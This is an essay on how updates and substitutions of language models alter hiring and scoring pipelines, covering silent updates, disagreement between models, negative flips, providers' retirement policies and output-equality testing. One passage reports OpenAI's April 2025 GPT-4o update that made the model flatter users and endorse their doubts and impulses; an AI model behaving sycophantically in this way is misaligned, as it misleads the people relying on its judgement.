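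*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), a study of political bias in OpenAI's GPT models, likewise found that biases persisted but changed form across updates. It seems reasonable to expect that a strong effect will often keep its direction when the model changes. On that basis, the bank could guess that the new model's scores still correlate positively with tellers' performance, but not that the coefficient is still 0.30.

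### A result that vanished under a dated name

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, June 2026) reports a much more abrupt change. Liu used GPT-4o to judge the answers of an AI agent that could choose among 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step or from first principles. In each round, GPT-4o compared an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a standard strategy. The agent became more likely to choose that strategy again if its answer won, and less likely if it lost. Liu trained the agent on one type of task, moved it to another, and measured how far its final mix of strategies differed from that of an agent trained only on the second type. A value of zero means that the earlier training did not affect the final mix.

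In May, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, all eight runs gave exactly zero, even though the procedure and the dated model identifier were the same. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

A more ordinary explanation is that the verdicts stopped arriving and every strategy kept its starting weight, which would produce exact zeros. A change in GPT-4o's preferences, even a complete one, would be very unlikely to do so, because the agent picks its strategies partly at random and two mixes should almost never match exactly. The calls in both months went through a third-party service, which could have failed or sent them to another model. Liu also discarded a separate GPT-4o result, with an accuracy of exactly zero, as a data artifact. When Liu reran the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the effect returned, at 1.25 in the same direction.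 OpenAI could have changed the model and then reversed the change, but the case is weak evidence of a silent update. An employer whose scores suddenly collapse should check the connection and the parser before concluding that the model changed.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a more convincing case. The researchers measured several biases in a Claude 4.6 model's yes-or-no answers, using an identifier whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. On a later date, one bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun refusing two veterinary questions. A single overall score could have hidden these differences. The change seems to have involved how often the model reasoned before answering. It did so on 59 percent of repeats in June, but on every repeat when the researchers later requested maximum effort to try to restore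 the old behavior.

Large changes are less surprising when the provider openly reserves the right to point a model name to a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment by Kirgis et al., who tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

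### Biases that stayed much the same

Not every repeat finds a large change. *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) reports a "notable level of consistency" between the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023 and GPT-3.5. The researchers tested OpenAI's models for 18 biases known from research on human decisions, such as overconfidence and risk aversion. They ran an early wave of tests between January 31 and February 4, 2023, and later repeated the tests with GPT-3.5.

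This is useful counterevidence because the tests concern managerial judgment, which is closer to rating applicants than finding primes is. But the early wave had only ten conversations per test. In one test, about a disease outbreak, ChatGPT preferred the certain option to the gamble in 7 of 10 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A test this small can show that a bias has not reversed, but it would miss a change big enough to matter at a cutoff.

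The consistency also did not extend to the next generation. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical answer but more biased on some questions of preference. In a classic logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, GPT-4 looked only for evidence that would confirm the rule more often than GPT-3.5 did. *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a summary from the article's publisher, INFORMS, describes the biases as fairly stable across business situations but liable to change between versions.

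### Predicting real outcomes before and after an update

None of these experiments measured whether a model's judgments matched later outcomes. For an employer, the most useful study would follow people scored by a language-model pipeline and compare how well scores from before and after an update predicted their job performance. No such study seems to have been published.

Research on essay scoring offers partial evidence, since it uses human ratings in place of later outcomes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that a new version would differ from the old one in severity but agree with human raters equally well. Severity shifted in all five cases, but agreement also clearly changed in four. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, moving from version 4 to 4.5 of the Sonnet model raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.06,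 and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. An employer that had seen the first upgrade improve agreement would have had no warning that the next would reduce it. Agreement with raters is weaker evidence than a prediction about someone's later work, because a human rater reads the same essay as the model and may be impressed by the same irrelevant features.

Medicine offers an example with real outcomes, though not with a language model. Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, sells hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier studies of the original version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction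 Model* found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version, using 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems.

The update probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much, because the studies covered different hospitals and patients. The original version's results varied by 0.36 between studies. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic's first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second is a different type of model trained on each hospital's own data. Most of the second version's alarms were still false, and the researchers who measured the higher figures advised every hospital to validate the model locally.

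Academic publishing may provide a direct test for language models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) collected scores from twenty models, made by three providers, for papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The models scored the papers between November 8 and 15, 2026, before the conference had decided which to accept. Once the decisions are out, anyone with the scores can compare how well successive model versions predicted them for the same papers. The timing matters because a model may have learned the outcome of an older case in training. Among papers that had already been decided, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 that it claimed to recognize, where about 5 acceptances would be expected.

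ICLR's decisions will be an imperfect criterion because its reviewers may use language models themselves. At another machine learning conference in 2026, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers whose rules forbade language models said they had used one anyway. If ICLR's reviewers do the same, a model's scores may match the decisions partly because reviewers used similar models to help make them. Supervisors shouldn't see selection scores before rating new hires for much the same reason.

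## Experiments that give the same cases to different models

An audit repeated a year later can't separate the effect of a new model from the effects of anything else that may have changed since. The comparison is cleaner when researchers give several models the same cases, with the same prompt and scoring rubric, so that only the model differs. They also need a noise baseline for each model, which is how much its answers vary when it is rerun on the same cases. If two models disagree no more than each does with itself, replacing one with the other may be no worse than rerunning the old one.

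### Disagreement between models and within one model

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, made both comparisons. They asked nine models from three vendors how much generative AI could help with 44 work tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 ratings per model. They then changed one thing at a time and measured how consistently the ratings ranked the 1,100 items, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

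| What differed between ratings | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Only chance (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Only chance (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |

Switching between Google's versions changed the ranking about as much as switching to another vendor. The rows come from different subsets of models, so small gaps between them mean little, but every change of model altered the ranking more than a rerun did. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard textbook that calls a reliability of 0.90 the bare minimum, and 0.95 desirable, for scores used to make decisions about individuals. One of the two reruns meets that minimum, and none of the model changes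 do.

These figures don't reflect any constant difference in severity, and severity varied widely. Rankings by any two of the nine models correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent with one model to 38 percent with another. If our support employer kept its fixed cutoff, switching between models that differed this much could lead it to invite almost nobody or more applicants than it could handle.

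In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), several models rated ten model answers to common interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" on every run, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini rated both "Leaning Hire" on every run. If an employer invited everyone rated "Leaning Hire" or above, switching between these models would reverse both decisions, and rerunning either model would not reveal the disagreement.

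The same experiment also found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro agreed less on how to rank the answers (a correlation of 0.25) than some pairs of models from different vendors (up to 0.87). But with only ten answers, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly −0.45 to 0.76 for the first correlation and 0.53 to 0.97 for the second. Because they overlap, I wouldn't base a purchasing policy on the comparison.

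### Résumé pairs with a known better candidate

Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using résumés constructed so that the better candidate is known in advance.

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and split each into required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a language model wrote a base résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications and a stronger one by adding the same number of preferred ones. A screener that compares two of these résumés should choose the one with more relevant qualifications. The researchers also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and adding different signals of race and gender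 to the two copies. The screener should abstain on these pairs. The researchers had both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write résumés to avoid favoring one company's style.

The table shows how often each model chose correctly on résumés written by Claude, and how often it rightly abstained on equal pairs in software engineering.

| Model | Better by one qualification | Better by three | Abstained on equal pairs |
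|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

All of these models have since been superseded, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest. It is more useful to know that most of the models gave similar results when candidates differed by three qualifications, but their results differed more when candidates were separated by only one. An employer that compares an old and a new model on obviously strong and weak applications will therefore tend to find them equivalent, although most of the uncertain decisions involve applicants near the cutoff.

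The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Averaged over all the unequal pairs, Llama 3.3 70B was right about 67 percent of the time and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 73 percent. But 94 percent of the larger model's errors were abstentions, so it chose the weaker candidate in only about 2 percent of pairs, compared with about 18 percent for the smaller model. The larger model is therefore much safer if a recruiter reviews every abstention, but not if the software treats an abstention as a rejection.

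Rewording the prompt affected some models far more than others. When people rephrased it, GPT-5's accuracy on the software jobs stayed at 0.94, while Gemma 3 12B's fell from 0.96 to 0.69. When a language model rephrased it, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in finding the better candidate stayed at 0.97, but it abstained on only 72 percent of equal pairs, down from 95 percent, a drop that a check of accuracy alone would have missed.

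The group differences also depended on the model. In pairs of equally qualified male and female wind turbine technicians, GPT-4o mini chose the woman 49 percent of the time and the man 33 percent, while GPT-5 chose each 17 percent of the time. The differences also varied with how race and gender were signaled. When an award or membership signaled them explicitly, the models wrongly preferred a White man to an equally qualified candidate in 14 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 25 percent for White women, Black men and Black women. When only names gave the signal, all four rates were between 10 and 12 percent. In software engineering, the models chose White applicants more often than Black applicants when they could abstain, but Black applicants more often when they had to choose, so changing the permitted answers can reverse the result of a bias audit.

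Castleman and colleagues regard success on these pairs as necessary for validity but not sufficient. The candidate with one more listed qualification is better by definition here, and nobody observed either candidate at work. Real résumés are also messier, and accuracy was 0.09 lower on average when the researchers built pairs the same way from anonymized Reddit résumés. They describe the order of the models as stable across settings, but at least one exception would matter to a buyer. Gemma 3 12B scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the generated software résumés (0.96 to 0.89) and lower on the real ones (0.81 to 0.90).

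### How a change of scorer alters later conclusions

Scores often feed into further analysis. Our support employer might use them to ask whether referrals bring in better applicants than job boards do, and the answer could depend on which model scored the applicants.

Labor economists have run into this problem with occupational exposure scores, which estimate how much of each job AI could affect. Many of these scores come from asking a language model to rate tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, using a rubric published in 2024. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied that rubric to identical tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57 percent. According to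 Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of occupations rated high risk was 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another.

The researchers then used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on the model. For counties, one model's scores gave a significant negative effect, while another's gave an insignificant positive one.

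Random scoring errors alone would not be expected to reverse a sign. Suppose an outcome y falls by 0.2 for each unit of true exposure, which has a variance of 1, and a model's score is true exposure plus an error e that is unrelated to exposure. The estimated slope is then

(−0.2 + cov(e, y)) / (1 + var(e))

If e has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to the outcome, the slope shrinks from −0.20 to −0.13 but stays negative. If the model overrates jobs that were growing for other reasons, so that cov(e, y) is 0.25, the slope becomes +0.03. In the same way, a new model that gives higher scores to applications that use the phrasing a recruitment agency teaches its clients could make that agency look like the best source of applicants.

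Part of the 2.4-fold difference in the exposure results could come from how the models scale their scores, because a model that spreads its scores half as widely produces a slope twice as large from the same ranking. The county result shows that a researcher's published conclusion could depend on the model, but the positive estimate is statistically insignificant and therefore only weak evidence of a positive effect, so the result doesn't show that the two models support opposite conclusions equally strongly.

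Models do not always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, about whether AI could learn tasks by reinforcement learning, and reports correlations of about 0.97 between its main model's scores for occupations and those of two other recent models. For individual tasks, the correlations were 0.87 to 0.90. The newer models may be more alike, but the choice of what to score also matters. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated the same job ads, and agreement between single models was 0.92 on how much manual skill a job needs but only 0.57 on how far a job complements AI with human abilities. A model change is therefore likely to cause an employer more trouble if the prompt asks about "leadership potential" than if it asks whether the applicant has a driving license.

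Whether the scorer's influence is large enough to matter also depends on how much data there is. Henseke and colleagues repeated their analyses with each of nine models and combined the results as

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average sampling variance, B is the variance of the estimates between models and m is the number of models. For pay, differences between models made up about a twentieth of the total, and all nine gave the same negative sign. For job vacancies, after the researchers accounted for remote work, the share was 98 percent: seven models gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones.

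Suppose nine models' validity coefficients for our support employer averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The choice of model would account for about 14 percent of the total variance with 150 hires and about 92 percent with 10,000. Most of a small employer's uncertainty comes from having few hires, but a very large employer can measure each model's validity so precisely that most of its uncertainty comes from the choice of model.

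### Cases that get worse when the average improves

Providers usually announce a new model with higher average scores. An average can rise while the model starts to fail cases that its predecessor handled. Suppose accuracy goes from 80 to 85 percent on cases with known answers:

| Percent of cases | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
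| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The five-point gain is the difference between the 11 percent of cases that improved and the 6 percent that got worse. The two averages alone would be consistent with any share of newly wrong cases between 0 and 15 percent.

Among 1,000 applicants, 60 who would have had a correct decision now get a wrong one. These errors may not be spread randomly. If 100 of the applicants have a career break and half of the new errors are in that group, 30 percent of the group go from a correct decision to a wrong one, even though the upgrade looks like an improvement.

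Computer scientists call such cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, here 6 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 7.5 percent, so it helps to check which rate a vendor quotes. *MUSCLE* (2024) notes that neither rate counts cases in which both models are wrong in different ways. For example, if the old model sent a good support applicant to the sales team and the new one sends that person to the warehouse, neither rate changes.

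The best recent measurements come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They called a question reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, no question met these criteria in at least 95% of the shuffles, so chance explains very little of what they found.

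| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
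| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every update that raised the average score, including the direct move from 5.4 to 5.6 Sol, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of questions. These rates are probably higher than an employer would see on easy work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline.

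The drop in following instructions was mostly due to formatting. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a looser scoring rule that ignored differences in surface formatting. As with GPT-4's answers about primes, the distinction mainly affects how an employer would fix the problem, starting with the parser or the prompt.

Xu and Wu's data also show that running each model only once is a poor way to detect declines. For every question, they drew one answer at random from each model and compared the answers. Across all the comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were on questions that had reliably got worse. The single runs therefore caught only 43 percent of the 202 reliable declines. At these rates, a team that runs its test cases once through each model would get many false alarms and miss more than half of the reliable declines.

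Sheng and Lu tested whether they could spot negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, without knowing the right answers. They used updates of small open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence identified negative flips well (AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85), but only among questions that the old model was already known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain. It also becomes impossible once a provider has retired the old model.

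A change in one component doesn't always change the final decision. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied replacing the retriever, the part of a pipeline that finds relevant passages for the model. When the new retriever missed a passage that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15 to 21 percent of cases. The share was this low mostly because the model had often answered these questions wrong with the old retriever too. Comparisons between models should therefore use the whole pipeline's decisions.

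Average performance sometimes gets worse too, so a newer model may be better at most tasks but worse at the one an employer needs. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested models on finding flaws in software requirements. GPT-5 had a median F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, of 0.43. Its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, 0.37 and 0.30.

### How testing programs evaluate essay-scoring engines

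Testing companies have used software to score essays for decades, so they have had to decide what evidence a new engine needs before its scores can be used. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) provides the most widely used criteria, which compare the engine's scores with those of trained human raters on the same essays.

| Check | Threshold |
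|---|---|
| Agreement between engine and human, as weighted kappa and as correlation | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two humans | No more than 0.10 |
| Difference in average score, all test takers | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
| Difference in average score, any subgroup | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

Quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for agreement by chance and penalizes large disagreements more heavily. If Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that get score i from the engine and j from the human, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two were unrelated, then

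κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The threshold of 0.70 is roughly where the engine's scores account for half of the variance in the human ones. Williamson, Xi and Breyer also want evidence that the engine measures relevant features of writing, that its scores relate to other measures as human scores do, and that the results hold across different essay topics.

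A testing program can repeat these checks when it upgrades its engine. They would catch many of the problems in this section, including the shifts in severity that accompanied all five version changes in the essay-scoring research described earlier. But two engines can both pass the checks without being interchangeable. If the old engine scores 0.15 standard deviations below the human raters and the new one 0.15 above, both engines pass, but the share of test takers who clear the cutoff rises from 44 to 56 percent when the cutoff is one that half would clear with human scores. Two engines that each correlate at 0.70 with human scores could also, in theory, be uncorrelated with each other. An employer that changes models therefore has to compare the new one with the old one as well as with people.

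The subgroup threshold can also be too loose for hiring. Suppose two groups have identical human scores, but the engine scores one group 0.10 standard deviations too high and the other 0.10 too low, which is just within the limit. If the cutoff would pass half of applicants, the ratio of the groups' pass rates is 0.85. If it would pass a tenth, the ratio is 0.70, well below four-fifths.

More recent work questions relying on raw agreement, because agreement depends on how consistent the human raters are as well as on how good the engine is. Suppose an engine's scores correlate at 0.84 with the average an essay would get from a very large number of raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.8, the engine correlates with it at 0.75 and passes. If the program hires more careless raters, with a reliability of 0.6, the same engine's correlation drops to 0.65 and it fails. Loukina, Madnani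 and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to Evaluate Automated Scoring Systems in the Presence of Label Noise*, recommend a measure that estimates how well the engine predicts the average over many raters. Calculating it requires two independent human ratings for at least some essays. An employer could do the same by having two supervisors independently rate some of the applications it uses to compare its models.

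### When models agree and are both wrong

Henseke and colleagues write a model's rating of an item as the sum of four parts: the true value, an error common to all models, an error specific to that model or related models, and a remainder specific to the item and the model. Comparing models reveals the last two parts. It can't separate the common error from the true value, because both are present in every model's rating.

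Suppose application scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is shared by two models and 0.1 is each model's own error. The models' scores then correlate at 0.9. If the shared part entirely reflects applicant quality, each model's scores correlate with quality at 0.95. But if 0.4 of that 0.9 comes from a bias toward polished prose that is unrelated to the job, the correlation with quality is only 0.71, while the correlation between the models is still 0.9. Adding a third model with the same bias, or averaging ten of them, wouldn't remove the bias.

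Different models make some of the same mistakes. Castleman and colleagues reported that 12 to 13 percent of errors were shared by more than half of their models. Human raters and outside measures can share the models' bias. Henseke and colleagues found that their scores predicted which workers reported using AI (AUC 0.72), but they note that public discussion of AI could have influenced both the models' ratings and what workers think of as AI.

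The constructed résumés avoid this problem because the right answer depends on how the researchers built each pair, not on anyone's opinion of it. An employer could build a few hundred such pairs for its own job and run them through every new model. The results would show whether the model still detects a missing qualification, but not whether people with that qualification do the job better.

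## What providers disclose and how an undisclosed change can be detected

An employer can run tests like these on a new model only if it knows the model has changed. With a hosted model, the employer can learn this from the provider's announcements or by noticing a change in the model's answers.

Besides studying the models, Facchini analyzed 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of use of six firms as they stood on October 29, 2026. Five of the firms developed the models in the audits, and the sixth, Together AI, hosts open-weight models made by others. One person coded all the passages, with help from a language model, so there is no measure of how far a second coder would agree. Most of the main points match the firms' own pages, but some need correction.

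### Notice periods on paper and in practice

The notice providers say they will give before retiring a model ranges from none to six months. The table compares the current policies of OpenAI, Together AI, Google, Mistral (*Model lifecycle policy*) and Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) with the notice they gave in recent cases.

| Firm | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice in recent cases |
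|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or less for safety or compliance reasons | 6 months for GPT-5 and o3; 3 months for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 62 days in every case since December 2025 |
| Together AI | 2 weeks, or 3 days before redirecting to an "upgrade" | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash; none in the changelog for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

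Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave about three months instead of the stated six. OpenAI's page confirms that the company announced GPT-4.1's retirement on October 14, 2026, and set the shutdown for January 14, 2027. But OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3, so short notice is not its usual practice. In the second case, Mistral deprecated Mistral Large 2.1 on February 27, 2026, and Facchini dates its retirement to May 31. Both notices fall short of the companies' current six-month rules, but neither company says when its rule took effect, so the notices may not have broken the rules in force at the time.

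A provider can also shorten the notice it promises. In a version of its *Model Deprecations* policy from about September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice and listed a date, at least a year away, until which each new model would remain available. Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the listed models, available past its guaranteed date, but on August 13, 2025, it announced the model's retirement with only 76 days' notice. Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice.

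Customers had no contractual claim to the longer period. Facchini found no clause in any of the firms' public contracts that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. Anthropic's 60-day period appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Google reserves the right to discontinue any API (the interface through which customers' software calls a model) at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may terminate their contracts if OpenAI materially reduces functionality, but this doesn't preserve the model they validated. Facchini looked only at public documents, and large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

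Even full notice is short compared with the time a validity study takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an identifier dated September 29, 2025, and Anthropic retired it 14 months later, on November 30, 2026. If our support employer had started using it in autumn 2025, hired 150 people by the end of that year and waited another year for their performance ratings, it would have had the study's results just after the model was retired.

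Providers also differ in how they handle requests for a retired model. Anthropic and Mistral return an error, so the pipeline stops and someone investigates. Google sometimes redirects the old name to a newer model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and announced in its changelog on October 8 that requests for that name now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog had given no earlier warning. Google redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash on the same day. In February, Google had said that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 11 days, but on the shutdown date it redirected the name to a newer preview model. A customer who expected an error would have received scores from a different model.

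Such a redirect can substantially change a pipeline's results. In Facchini's venture-screening audit, the premium for elite degrees was 0.41 standard deviations with Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and 0.61 with 3.8 Flash in October. Facchini requested 3.8 Flash by name, but anyone still requesting 3.7 Flash would also have reached 3.8 Flash.

Together AI redirects an old model's name to a new model after three days if it considers the new model an upgrade, with the same architecture and strongly compatible behavior. For larger changes, it promises not to redirect the name, because doing so silently "would be misleading". Together AI decides which changes count as upgrades, and its criteria don't include whether job applicants get the same scores.

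Announcements may also fail to reach the people responsible for the pipeline. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model they plan to retire. If a software vendor runs the pipeline, the email goes to the vendor. Anthropic advises customers who reach its models through a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves rather than rely on an email.

### What a pinned version leaves open

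It is often impossible to tell from an identifier alone whether it is pinned to one version or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because Anthropic changed its naming system between the two. Mistral moves "mistral-medium-3" to each new minor version and keeps "mistral-medium-3-5" fixed. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable model.

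Other software can override an employer's choice of a fixed model name. When some users update Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it replaces a saved fixed name for Fable 5 with the moving alias "fable" and notifies them once. An employer should therefore check the model name in the requests its pipeline sends as well as in its settings file.

Pinning fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of an existing identifier. Facchini found that only Anthropic made such a promise without restrictions, though Mistral's current policy also rules out silent updates to generally available models. Anthropic adds that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. Anthropic judges these differences minor for models in general, but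 a two-point shift could be major for a pipeline with a cutoff of 70.

An employer may also lose settings or custom-trained models that were part of its validated pipeline. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and its newer models already rejected any value but the default. An employer that had validated Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero therefore can't keep that setting with the recommended successor, Sonnet 5.5. Google deprecated the same setting in July. At OpenAI, a model that a customer has trained further retires along with the model it is based on. From January 6, 2027, customers can no longer start such training through the self-serve platform, so they can't train a like-for-like replacement there.

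Some responses include a code that can help reveal a change in how the model is served. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes one, the "system fingerprint", which identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. It changes when the customer alters the request or when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which may happen a few times a year. But in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer logged two different codes in four calls to an older model. The provider may have been running several configurations at once, so a new code is weak evidence of a new configuration. Storing the code with each score is still useful, because one that has never appeared before gives the employer a reason to check.

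Soto Valero (2026) writes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that users can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it.

### Two incidents in the companies' own accounts

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began reversing the update on April 28. It explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

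A recruiter who pasted applications into ChatGPT that weekend would have had them rated by a different model from the week before, under the same name. Weekly checks on Wednesdays would have missed the change, because April 23 was before the update and April 30 was after its reversal. Software that requests a dated version of GPT-4o through the API is better protected. Dated versions also stay in the API until January 2027, whereas GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

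The second incident affected models whose weights had not changed. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so the company saw no way for drift to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A third disrupted the step that selects the model's next word.

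About eight of our employer's 1,000 applications would have gone to the wrong servers at the lower rate, and 160 at the peak rate. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped, which made users' complaints hard to interpret. Pinning the model version would not have helped. A strict parser would have caught some of the garbled answers, but not a score of 62 that should have been 74.

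### How to test whether the outputs have changed

A model's answers vary from run to run, so an employer needs many answers from before and after the suspected change, and a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a widely used version of this test.

When our employer validates the pipeline, it would pick 25 stored applications, send each one through ten times, and keep the 250 answers as a reference sample. Later it would send the same applications through ten times each, with the same prompt and settings. It would then need a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two texts have the same character or word fragment, which is crude but needs few samples.

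For each application, the employer calculates the average similarity between two old answers (S₁), between two new answers (S₂), and between an old and a new answer (S₁₂). The distance between the two samples is

D = S₁ + S₂ − 2S₁₂

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so D is close to zero. If S₁ is 0.60, S₂ is 0.64 and S₁₂ is 0.54, D is 0.16. To find out whether chance could explain this, the employer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the answers to each application 1,000 times, recalculating D each time. If three shuffles give a distance of 0.16 or more, the p-value is about 0.004, and a change is the more likely explanation.

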